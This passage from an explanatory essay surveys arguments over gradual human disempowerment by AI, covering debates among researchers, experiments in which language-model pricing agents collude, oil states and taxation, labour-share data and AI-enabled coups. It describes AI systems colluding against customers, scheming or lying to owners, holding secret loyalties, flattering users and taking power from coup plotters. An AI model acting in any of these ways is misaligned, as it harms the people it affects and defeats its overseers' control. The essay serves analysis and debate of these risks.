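Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who referred Kulveit back to Kosoy's objection, claimed that gradual disempowerment would not be an existential problem in a world that had solved single/single alignment. He argued that people could ask their AI systems where a proposed way of running a company or a country would lead, and choose another if the answer was total disempowerment. The people who control organisations would want honest AI systems and would have AI representatives looking after their personal interests. Shareholders who saw that they were losing power could vote against the change. Greenblatt thought this would not require coordination, since each person's wish to keep power would be enough.

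Kulveit doubted that individuals have this much control even now. He argued that chief executives and prime ministers largely serve the logic of the institutions they nominally lead. In return they receive some of the institution's power, status and money, mostly without noticing the bargain. He also asked who would be consulting the honest advisers. For example, a citizen's AI system might confirm that her country is on the way to disempowerment and that the government needs radical reform. But because people loyal to the government oversee the system's controls, it would politely decline to tell her how to bring the reform about and would offer her mental health advice.

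Greenblatt could fairly say this system fails his condition, because it doesn't serve the citizen. But Kulveit's example suggests the condition may be very hard to meet. Kulveit thought today's AI systems are not aligned with individual people at all, and that nobody is seriously trying to align them that way. So the two could agree about what would happen if every person had a wholly loyal AI, and still disagree about whether to expect a catastrophe.

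Another defender of the 2025 paper thought Greenblatt's advisers would be too slow. The defender argued that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that takes days or weeks to let people reach an informed decision will not survive. Greenblatt answered that people need not make the decisions, and that their AI systems can run everything at full speed as long as people still decide who gets to spend the profits.

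The defender replied with a simplified scenario. Teams A and B each consist of people and AI, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. The people in A ask their AI system to make A as powerful as possible. The people in B ask for the same thing, provided they remain in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive but its people would no longer be in power.

This is the two-firm example without its later years. Greenblatt first questioned that omission, asking why both teams couldn't survive. Greenblatt then proposed a version in which B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every lead equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's AI system can copy whatever A's system does to gain power and still let people decide how to use the resources in the end. B then has almost a 50 percent chance of winning.

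Suppose alignment is not yet solved and B spends a month on safety work that succeeds half the time. B now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in a third of cases, and its people stay in control in half of those, so their chance falls from one in two to one in six. Greenblatt accepted that this would be a serious loss, but called it a failure to align AI in a race, not gradual disempowerment. B also has to do the safety work only once.

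The defender expected this burden to recur even with systems that really are aligned. Someone must still check each system before it is responsible to trust it, and careful checking will take substantial resources every time. A loyal system might also tell its owners that it can build a successor that will let them win the competition but has only a 90 percent chance of being aligned. Owners who fear losing might agree. After seven such choices in a row, the chance that the current system is still aligned is less than one half.

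The successor example is one of the stronger replies to Christiano's original question because it identifies the decision. The AI system is honest, the owners understand the odds, and each choice may be reasonable given what their rivals are doing. The example also fits Critch's calculation better than most, since one bad successor could permanently end the chain. But it still ends with a misaligned system, so Greenblatt could accept the whole example and still hold that aligned systems are safe. The disagreement would then be about whether alignment is likely to last.

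Greenblatt conceded that most ordinary people might lose their jobs quickly, but argued that some people would keep control and that feeding everyone else would be cheap, at about 1 percent of today's world output. Another participant answered that feeding people is a low bar, and that letting them live as comfortably as they do now takes nearly all of today's output. Greenblatt's position therefore leaves room for power to concentrate in a small group.

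### Would corrigible AI prevent it?

A commenter on a review of the 2025 paper went further than Greenblatt, claiming that gradual disempowerment is exactly the kind of problem that corrigibility would solve. A corrigible AI system is generally one that lets people correct it or switch it off, but the commenter meant, more specifically, one that works as an extension of its user. Such a system would be like artificial legs, whereas an ordinary AI agent is more like a sedan chair, whose carriers may have their own ideas about where to go. The commenter admitted that nobody yet has a technical plan for building this kind of corrigible system.

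Corrigible systems would help North and South, because each board could restore its check-ins whenever it liked. A bad year would not become permanent, and the firms could still reach an agreement later. This removes the most frightening feature of the production web, the point after which nobody can stop the companies. But corrigible systems would not get the two firms from 8 to 10, because the boards would still be in the same race.

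Corrigible AI systems would do nothing for people who aren't their users. If a firm replaces its drivers with a corrigible system, the system acts for the firm's board and the drivers still lose their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with that loss, which happens whether or not the system is corrigible. Giving each driver a corrigible assistant would help her write a better letter to the council, but it would not make the council depend on her.

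A co-author of the 2025 paper said, without being certain, that even fully aligned personal representatives might be unable to solve important collective action problems in people's favour. The co-author compared people to a troop of monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have human lawyers who sincerely work for them. Other people in the city care only about their own growth and security, and they get richer because they spend all their time on business. The government and companies offer enormous sums for the forest. Eventually even the monkeys with savings have to sell, and then they spend the money on rent.

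The lawyers in this story are loyal, but their monkey clients produce nothing the city wants, so representing them is a handicap. The size of the handicap depends on how far caution puts an AI at a disadvantage, which Christiano and Critch argued about. The story also assumes that the monkeys can't change the city's laws, whereas people start with the laws, the land and the police on their side.

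### Do AI agents cooperate when it pays?

The co-author suggested that the dispute might depend on whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everybody gets smarter together. If local governments in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might stop the race, or they might invent cleverer threats. Recent experiments on pricing give part of an answer, because sellers who want to keep prices high face the same kind of dilemma as North and South.

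In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated a market with four firms, each run by a language model. Lee used the cheapest model from each of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and instructed each one to maximise its firm's long-run profit, without mentioning coordination. The models could not communicate, but each saw the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run.

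If all four firms charge the monopoly price of about 2.05, each earns about 0.20 a round. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the other three earn 0.08 each. If all four compete fully, the price is about 1.33 and each earns 0.08. An obedient adviser who thought only about the current round would cut the price, and every firm would end up earning 0.08.

Many of the models did much better than that. When all four firms used Anthropic's model, they got 79 percent of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. With Google's model they got 72 percent of the way, and with DeepSeek's 24 percent. Firms using OpenAI's model earned no more than they would have under competition, because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. Mixing models did not reliably restore competition, although the market with one firm using each model was significantly less collusive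 than the average market where every firm used the same model.

So AI agents can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma without a contract, a court or any communication. This counts against the idea that obedient systems must end up with the worse result for their owners. But although each firm's agent served its firm well, their cooperation harmed the customers, whom none of the agents represented. At the monopoly price, buyers pay about 54 percent more than under competition, and nearly a quarter of potential purchases do not happen, compared with less than 2 percent under competition.

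Lee also found that the model that raised prices the most did not earn the most. In mixed markets, Google's model opened with the highest price but earned less than Anthropic's and DeepSeek's models, because the others charged slightly less. A firm that kept its check-ins in the hope that others would follow might face the same problem, since rivals that showed slightly less restraint would benefit.

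Cooperation seems to depend heavily on what the agents can see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one makes every sale. Pricing programs that learn only from experience usually ended up charging close to cost. Language models could keep prices high when they saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose a price every round. When they received only a summary of past results and updated their strategy every 25 or 50 rounds, their prices moved towards the competitive level.

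To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with slightly different products, running each variant five times. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices the most. The models discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their written notes when they had the full history and visible prices, but in only 3 to 6 percent when they had summaries and hidden prices. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were few runs and their results varied widely, but its direction makes sense, since an agent can't reward or punish behavior it can't see.

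This makes the pricing results less reassuring about check-ins. Anyone can look up a competitor's price, but check-ins happen in private. North can't tell whether South's directors really questioned their software last month or gave it only ten minutes. Agents might therefore learn to cooperate on prices, at customers' expense, long before they learn to cooperate on the human supervision that would protect customers.

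Patience also matters, as the arithmetic for North and South suggests. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar agents that both care about future profits keep prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents tend to weaken this effect, but a difference in model size alone does not. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger model kept its price high and the smaller one followed.

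Replacing one of the agents may not help customers either. In a small pilot experiment for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two firms run by an OpenAI model played 30 rounds in each of five markets. They settled into collusion in three markets, and prices stayed above the monopoly level in the other two. When the experimenters replaced one firm's agent, the new agent started near the highest price allowed. The collusion ended, but prices rose. This slightly resembles Critch's claim that some processes continue no matter who carries out the steps, though five markets are very few, and the new agents may have started high only because they had seen the price ceiling.

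None of these experiments tests the loss of leverage. In the pricing markets, a formula represents the customers and gives them some power, because they buy less when prices rise. This is why the monopoly price in Lee's market is about 2 and not the maximum of 5. The sellers have nobody else to sell to, and no customer runs out of money because a seller has automated her job. Vaid's experiments have no customers or citizens.

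A more relevant experiment would let the automated firms buy from one another as well as from people, and would raise the firms' share of total demand step by step. The experimenters would record which goods the firms still made for people and at what price, and check whether each agent kept following its owner's instructions. If people got fewer goods or paid higher prices only in runs where agents stopped obeying, that would support Christiano and Greenblatt. If this happened while every agent obeyed, it would support Kulveit and colleagues.

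## Do economies, states and cultures serve people because they need them?

History offers rough tests of whether institutions serve people because they need them, though nobody has yet run an experiment in which automated firms gradually stop needing human customers. Some governments have grown rich without taxing their citizens, and others have suddenly needed millions of soldiers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people should gain rights when institutions come to depend on them and see those rights weaken when that dependence ends. The second prediction matters more for AI but is harder to check, because institutions have rarely stopped needing people altogether.

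### Needing people is not enough

Cotton planters in the American South depended almost completely on enslaved workers and treated them as property. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, labour was scarce across the continent. English lords tried to freeze wages by law in 1351 and eventually failed, while lords in much of eastern Europe bound their peasants to the land over the following centuries. The economist Evsey Domar argued in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) that scarce labour makes bondage more profitable for landowners, and that whether they can impose it depends on government policy.

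Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need from them. In Qatar, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the work but have few political rights. Citizens receive generous benefits, although their labour matters much less to the economy.

These cases count against the strong version of the claim, that human participation is the only thing keeping societies aligned with people. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They reply that even those societies relied on people, who kept some influence, and that a system that fails to support basic human needs eventually collapses. That limit is loose, since slavery lasted more than two centuries in what became the United States and took a civil war to end. The cases count less against the weaker claim that a group's position worsens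 when nobody needs it, because by striking or revolting, people can at least hurt a master who depends on them.

### Do governments with oil listen less?

Rentier states are the closest thing to a test of that weaker claim. If a government is funded by oil, its citizens cannot threaten it by withholding taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other factors. The pattern also held outside the Middle East and was similar for other minerals. One explanation he tested was the lack of pressure from taxpayers.

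Comparisons between countries can mistake older differences for effects of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so oil may not explain why it is less democratic than Denmark. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) instead followed countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and tested whether they became less democratic as they came to rely more on oil, gas or minerals. They generally did not, and many of the tests even suggested that resources helped democracy.

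Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long time span hides a change in who received the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry and began to collect the profit themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil became an obstacle to democratic transitions only after this change. The leverage argument would predict this, because oil does not free a ruler from needing taxpayers until the ruler gets the revenue.

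Later reviews generally support Ross, although he wrote one of them. His *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, but did not find the same for other minerals. Anar Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2014) pooled published estimates and also found a negative link between oil and democracy, though the link varied considerably between regions.

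The finding that has held up best is about dictatorships that survive, but the 2025 argument depends on democracies decaying once they can do without their citizens. Norway was a democracy long before it found large oil fields in 1969 and remains one. Oil also frees a government only from relying on taxpayers. The ruler of an oil state still needs clerks, police officers and soldiers, some of whom AI might also replace. The evidence from oil states could therefore understate the danger, but nobody can tell from it by how much.

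### Taxes, armies and the vote

If taxation gives people leverage, raising taxes should make them more demanding. Ross tested this on the same countries and years in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004). High taxes by themselves made no difference, but countries tended to become more democratic when taxes were high relative to the services people received. This fits the worry about living on state payments, since a household that pays little tax and receives a lot has less reason to complain.

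An experiment gives firmer evidence for the first step. Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) studied a campaign to collect property tax in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where almost nobody had paid it before. Collectors visited neighbourhoods chosen at random from a group of 356. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work. Being asked for money made them want a say, but the leverage argument also requires the government to give them one, which is a separate question.

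Military service provides the best evidence that a government's need for people can matter more than their votes. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied top inheritance tax rates in 19 countries between 1816 and 2000. They found that extending the vote did little to raise those rates, but mobilising a mass army for war raised them sharply. Their explanation is that low taxes on the rich seem unfair when the government is sending ordinary men to fight. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), they linked the later fall in top tax rates partly to weapons that made mass armies unnecessary. That is close to a historical example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, which is that machines will replace people and the concessions those people had won will then shrink.

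The vote has proved more durable. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, near the end of the First World War, and let servicemen vote at 19. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but nobody in either country lost the vote as a result. A defender of the 2025 argument can fairly answer that both governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes, so citizens had lost only one source of leverage.

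Military service has often failed to bring rights, too. Prussia conscripted men from 1814 and kept a voting system weighted by wealth until 1918. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of them from voting until the 1960s. Women in New Zealand, by contrast, won the vote in 1893 without having been soldiers.

Governments that invest in people because they need them may not be trying to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues describe mass schooling as a response to states' dependence on their citizens, and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan argues that governments expanded primary schooling after civil wars largely to teach obedience and prevent another rebellion. Kulveit and colleagues' other examples, South Korea and Taiwan, support their argument better. They argue that authoritarian governments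 there had to educate their people and establish the rule of law to develop, and that this helped produce democracies about two generations later.

### Pensioners and children

Most rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and children, although pensioners no longer work and children do not yet. Some of this spending does reflect leverage, because governments wanted the present service of workers or the future service of children. Germany introduced old-age pensions in 1889, when its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, was trying to draw workers away from the socialists. Britain let local authorities provide school meals in 1906, after the army had turned away large numbers of unfit volunteers during the Boer War.

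The American case is harder to explain this way. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) describes how Social Security, the public pension, changed older Americans' political behaviour. Before the programme grew, they took part in politics less than younger people did. The pension gave them income, free time and something to defend, and they became some of the country's most active citizens. When politicians proposed cuts, older Americans protested and often won. In Campbell's account, state payments helped to create political influence, unlike in the imagined country where citizens lose their influence by living on them.

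Votes may matter less than this suggests. In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (2004), Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990. After adjusting for wealth and the age of the population, they found that democracies did not spend noticeably more than dictatorships on pensions and other social programmes. Kulveit and colleagues could take this as a sign that governments respond to something other than elections, but that could as easily be custom or the demands of an ageing population as the need for labour.

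Pensioners and children don't show how a state would treat people if it needed hardly anyone, because most of them have working relatives, whose position AI would weaken too. For states, the evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that rulers who need their people less can ignore them for longer. It weakens the prediction that rights and benefits will disappear once the need that first led to them has gone, because many have lasted decades beyond that point.

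### The American labour share

Kulveit and colleagues cite a labour share of about 60 percent for the United States and write that it has stayed "remarkably stable" for over a century. That was a fair description in 1961, when the economist Nicholas Kaldor made this kind of stability famous, but it is now out of date, at least for American business.

The labour share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 percent of GDP, so it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the 60 percent. But within the series, the share fell by about a sixth, from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026).

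A newer figure uses another base, gross domestic income. The Commerce Department put employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of it in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which the figure is below half. It is lower than the Bureau's figure because the Bureau also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work.

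AI cannot have started the decline in labour's share of US national income, because it began in 2001. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a November speech in which Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until then. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain only part of the fall. Barr gave three possible explanations from research: technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. He also said that the fall had been particularly steep over the past year, which might suggest that AI contributed to that year's drop.

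The Bureau's figures allow a rough check. The labour share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of that unit. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, American businesses' labour costs per unit rose by 1.4 percent and their prices by 4.7 percent. Dividing 1.014 by 1.047 gives about 0.97, so the share fell by roughly 3 percent of its earlier level. Hours worked rose slightly, and output per hour grew by 2.1 percent, about its long-run average.

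Businesses employed slightly more labour than a year earlier and raised prices much faster than their labour costs rose, which is not what large-scale replacement of workers would look like. The third quarter may look different, since output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent and unit labour costs fell, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But productivity figures often vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

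The decline in labour's share shows that the economy's reliance on paid work is less fixed than the 2025 argument's opening suggests, which supports the argument by making a further fall easier to imagine. But Kulveit and colleagues also put consumer spending at a fairly steady 70 percent or so of GDP. Households evidently kept buying while labour's share fell, with the help of other income, so demand does not follow wages as closely as the argument implies.

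### Fewer jobs for the young

Research on jobs is a more direct way to look for AI's effect. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study in August 2026 whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. But they found that in the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

The Banque de France, the French central bank, reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI since late 2022. It could not detect a fall in the total number of people employed.

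The two findings may be less at odds than they seem, because hiring changes before headcount does. Suppose a firm has 200 employees, and 20 leave and 20 join each year. If it uses AI instead of filling a quarter of the vacancies, hiring drops by 25 percent, but after a year the firm still has 195 employees. A statistician could easily miss that 2.5 percent fall in headcount, even though graduates looking for jobs would notice the drop in hiring at once. The same pattern could have other causes, since interest rates also rose sharply from 2022, and employers who want to save money usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone.

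If AI is responsible, these young workers are the first group whose labour some employers have begun to do without. That would be some evidence that the need for people is shrinking, but it would not yet show that institutions treat people worse as a result. Testing that would mean checking whether employers train young people less or governments give them less attention, and accounting for other possible causes.

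### Could people live on capital instead?

The most common objection to the economic part of the argument is that people do not need wages. If machines do the work, people can own the machines or tax their owners. Most machines would then still serve human customers.

For most Americans, ownership would have to change a good deal first. The bottom half of households hold about 2 percent of the country's wealth, according to Barr's speech, and the top tenth hold nearly three-quarters. If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same return, the bottom half would get 2 percent of national income, or 4 percent of the average income per household. The economy would have to be 25 times its present size for their average income to match today's national average. Even this overstates their income, because much of their wealth is in homes and cars that AI would not make more productive.

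This might still turn out well. If AI made the economy 25 times as large, even a tiny share of it could buy a good life. Transfers could also fill the gap much sooner, although Kulveit and colleagues would say that this would only shift the burden to the state.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, disputes the idea that owners would stay in charge, arguing that passive ownership gives little control over an economy that somebody else understands and operates. Like Duvenaud, Millidge uses the example of the English landed aristocracy. The great landowners dominated Parliament on the eve of industrialisation, but power gradually passed to people who built and ran things. Millidge argues that human shareholders would likewise be passive owners if AI ran the companies.

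The history supports him on power. Cheap imported grain lowered farm rents from the 1870s, governments taxed inherited estates more heavily, and from 1911 the House of Lords could no longer permanently block laws. But the process took more than a century, and many of the families remained rich. The dukes of Westminster still own much of Mayfair and Belgravia, two of London's most expensive districts.

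The comparison also fits less well if people own a share of everything, including the AI companies, because the landowners' main asset was farmland, which lost value relative to factories. And much of the pressure on the aristocracy came from workers and voters whom the new economy needed. If AI replaced those workers, the pressure on human owners would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from AI systems or the few people who controlled them. English history therefore leaves the economic part of the claim open, though it does show that a group can own wealth without directing the economy.

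### Who carries a culture?

Cultures need people to carry them on, but this need is a slow safeguard. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, practised celibacy and so depended on converts and adopted children. Their numbers have fallen from several thousand in the first half of the nineteenth century to a handful, but the decline took well over a hundred years.

Kulveit and colleagues offer one early example of a cultural pattern that machines help to reproduce. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. A few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small. The model stored the pattern, but people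 still did most of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating.

The largest body of data on AI and people's judgement comes from *Who's in Charge?*, the 2026 study of everyday use of AI assistants. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Other Claude models rated the conversations so that no researcher had to read private messages. Two of the four people who wrote the study also co-wrote the 2025 paper, and the other two worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

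The study calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. The models rated each conversation's potential to cause any of these as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case of reality distortion, an assistant might confirm a user's belief in a government plot. In a severe case of value judgement distortion, a user might trust only the assistant to decide what is right. In a severe case of action distortion, a user might hand over decisions in many parts of life.

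Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, and the other two kinds each occurred in at least 0.01 percent. At 100 million conversations a day, a conservative assumption according to the study, there would be about 76,000 conversations with severe reality distortion each day. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 percent of those about software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of use.

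The models also flagged signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message that the assistant wrote. They flagged such signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, and of distorted value judgements in none. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a decision seldom go back to tell the chatbot. The ratings are also approximate. In a comparison with human raters, more than 95 percent of the models' ratings were within one level of the human's, but one level on the four-level scale can be the difference between "moderate" and "severe".

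None of this measures leverage. By the study's definition, a laid-off bus driver who sees her situation clearly and acts on her values is fully empowered, even though the city no longer needs her. The definition would also count a minister as disempowered for believing an assistant's flattery, though the country still has to listen to him. The study covers one company's product for one week and has no comparison with people who took the same questions to a friend or a horoscope. It is therefore not enough to establish the claim about culture, because it cannot show whether a society's shared beliefs are drifting, let alone whether machines carrying those beliefs are the cause.

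It does bear on why people might not resist. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the study could not determine whether the assistant had changed or different people had begun to leave feedback. A company that trained its assistant on this kind of approval could make it more agreeable and worse for its users while still pleasing them.

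## Would everyone lose power, and would the loss be permanent?

Even in an oil state that ignores most of its citizens, some people hold power. Kulveit and colleagues predict a more extreme outcome, in which humanity as a whole loses its influence and may never get it back. Some critics reply that a few people would keep power, and others that people would notice the loss in time to reverse it. Other readers doubt that people ever had such influence, or think that losing it peacefully might be acceptable. These disputes are partly about what "disempowerment" means.

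### Three meanings of the word

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination means somebody holds illegitimate power over other people. A basketball coach who decides how a team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit, has power over them without dominating them. Incapacitation means people lose the ability to build a good life, including finding food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

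People can be disenfranchised, dominated or impoverished without suffering all three. Bales imagines AI systems that control the rest of the galaxy but leave humanity most of the Earth's resources. People might live well and govern themselves, yet have no say in most of what civilisation does. Conversely, a human dictator with a loyal robot army could dominate and impoverish almost everybody without disenfranchising humanity, because Bales counts even one person's whims as human influence.

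Bales studied AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and set gradual routes aside. In Bales's analysis, the case for the worst outcomes is strongest if some systems have goals so broad that they would always seek more resources. Systems with modest goals would each take little, but many of them together might leave people without enough. Bales wrote that modelling such interactions would need a separate paper. Critch's production web and the 2025 argument are both attempts to describe them.

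### Some people would still own the machines

A commenter on the 2025 paper agreed that societies probably serve people partly because they rely on human work and thought. But the commenter expected the loss of that reliance to concentrate power in a few people, or in plainly misaligned AI systems, and doubted that it would disempower everyone as long as three conditions held:

- Developers who want to can stop their AI systems from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements.
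- No powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
- Nobody faces a situation in which a war that might destroy humanity looks like a good idea.

Under these conditions, owners would know what their AI systems were doing and could redirect them. Legislators would see when the state's systems produced terrible results. The commenter was not sure that the first condition would hold. He or she guessed that AI able to replace people had a 20 percent chance of scheming and, if it did not scheme, a 10 percent chance of serious lying. The chance of one or the other is then about 28 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1).

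The commenter also asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. If AI runs a company well, the profits still go to its owners, who can spend them as they like. And if people were starving while the government spent everything on more AI, a politician could win votes by promising to stop that spending.

One of the paper's co-authors agreed with much of this, but could imagine serious disempowerment without any condition fully breaking down. Companies can do great harm by optimising ruthlessly without lying outright. AI systems could also gain decision-making power without any legal rights, because competition rewards firms that let them decide. The co-author expected the condition on rights to weaken first. Another participant added that an AI system could act through a willing person's bank account and legal identity.

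The co-author pointed out that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing. The commenter replied that they still get paid. This is a strong reply because a person can profit from a firm without understanding it. Everyone would lose power only if owners stopped receiving the money or stopped deciding how to use it. Kulveit tries to explain the second possibility by describing officials who become figureheads. The prediction that most people will lose influence requires neither change, so it is better supported than the prediction that everyone will.

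*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) mainly predicts that power will become concentrated. The curse is that states and companies that earn their money from AI lose their reason to invest in ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument.

Their most distinctive argument is that AI would let money buy more than it does today. At present, an investor with a billion dollars cannot easily turn it into great science, because gifted people are rare, it takes talent to recognise them, and many of them care more about their work than about money. But an investor could cheaply make as many copies of an excellent AI researcher as the available computers could run, and the copies would work on whatever the investor chose. Investment funds might start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for a single founder. A talented person without money would then lose the usual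 means of overtaking the rich.

Drago and Laine conclude that whoever has capital when AI replaces labour will have a "permanent advantage". In their best case, the world resembles a much richer, more unequal Norway where hardly anyone's position changes. In a worse case, a hereditary aristocracy descends from the people who were rich when AI replaced labour.

In this account, competing firms first hire fewer juniors, then stop hiring them, and then dismiss staff further and further up the hierarchy, because rivals who do so pull ahead. But the intelligence curse does not depend on many principals or many systems, because one government with one obedient AI system would also lose its reason to invest in citizens. That makes the argument closer to the taxless government than to the production web. Owners may not be secure either. In the last stage that Drago and Laine describe, some boards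 replace even their chief executives because AI makes better decisions, and an owner who insists on making decisions could face similar pressure.

In a coup, somebody takes power on purpose. Davidson, who had mostly failed to find a distinctive version of gradual disempowerment, wrote *AI-enabled coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusals can defeat a coup. According to the paper, the main dangers are AI systems loyal to a leader instead of the law, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having sole access to the most powerful systems.

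| | Does anyone need to want power? | Who has power at the end? | How does the number of parties matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production web | No | No human | Competition between companies drives the process |
| Intelligence curse | No | Mostly the owners of capital and AI | Competition speeds it up, but one state with one system is enough |
| AI-enabled coup | Yes | One person or a small group | More parties with equally good AI make a coup harder |

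A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems and could not easily use other people to check them. If so, the few people who seized power might later lose it to the AI systems. That would answer the commenter's question about how the owners lose, but it drops the assumption that the AI is aligned.

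### Would people notice and push back?

A loss that takes decades gives people time to object. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) earlier described how a slow process might still end in catastrophe. It contrasts decisive risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, with accumulative risk. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

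In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, fabricated evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Government surveillance has increased and public trust in government has fallen. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society sometimes recovers a little but becomes more fragile overall.

In this scenario institutions break down, while in the 2025 argument they might work better than ever, but for somebody other than the public. People are less likely to notice the second kind of change. Unlike a blackout, which alarms everybody, a benefits office that pays on time but ignores appeals alarms only the people who appeal.

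Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both accounts in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He calls them technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. In his view, they describe feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process. He lists several ways societies have changed the course of a technology or might do so with AI.

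People act on what they believe is happening, even when they are wrong. If depositors believe a sound bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. If the public blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, that anger will still have political effects. People also organise against new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He imagines a bloc of "AI loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, in conflict with a resistance movement.

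Early decisions can also fix a technology's course. An act of Parliament in 1846 settled Britain's dispute over the width of railway tracks, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped to spread the same width in the United States, which had used more than twenty widths. Countries also differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control of the country's economy and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at several speeds and along several paths, which makes a single worldwide loss of human power less likely. Individuals will also react differently, with some growing attached to AI companions and defending them, and others resenting systems that seem to limit their freedom.

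Jedlička combines these points in the idea of a "social singularity". The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI development transforms the world. A social singularity happens when people expect that point and react strongly enough to redirect AI, perhaps before the technology arrives. Predicting disempowerment could then lead people to prevent it, making the prediction false.

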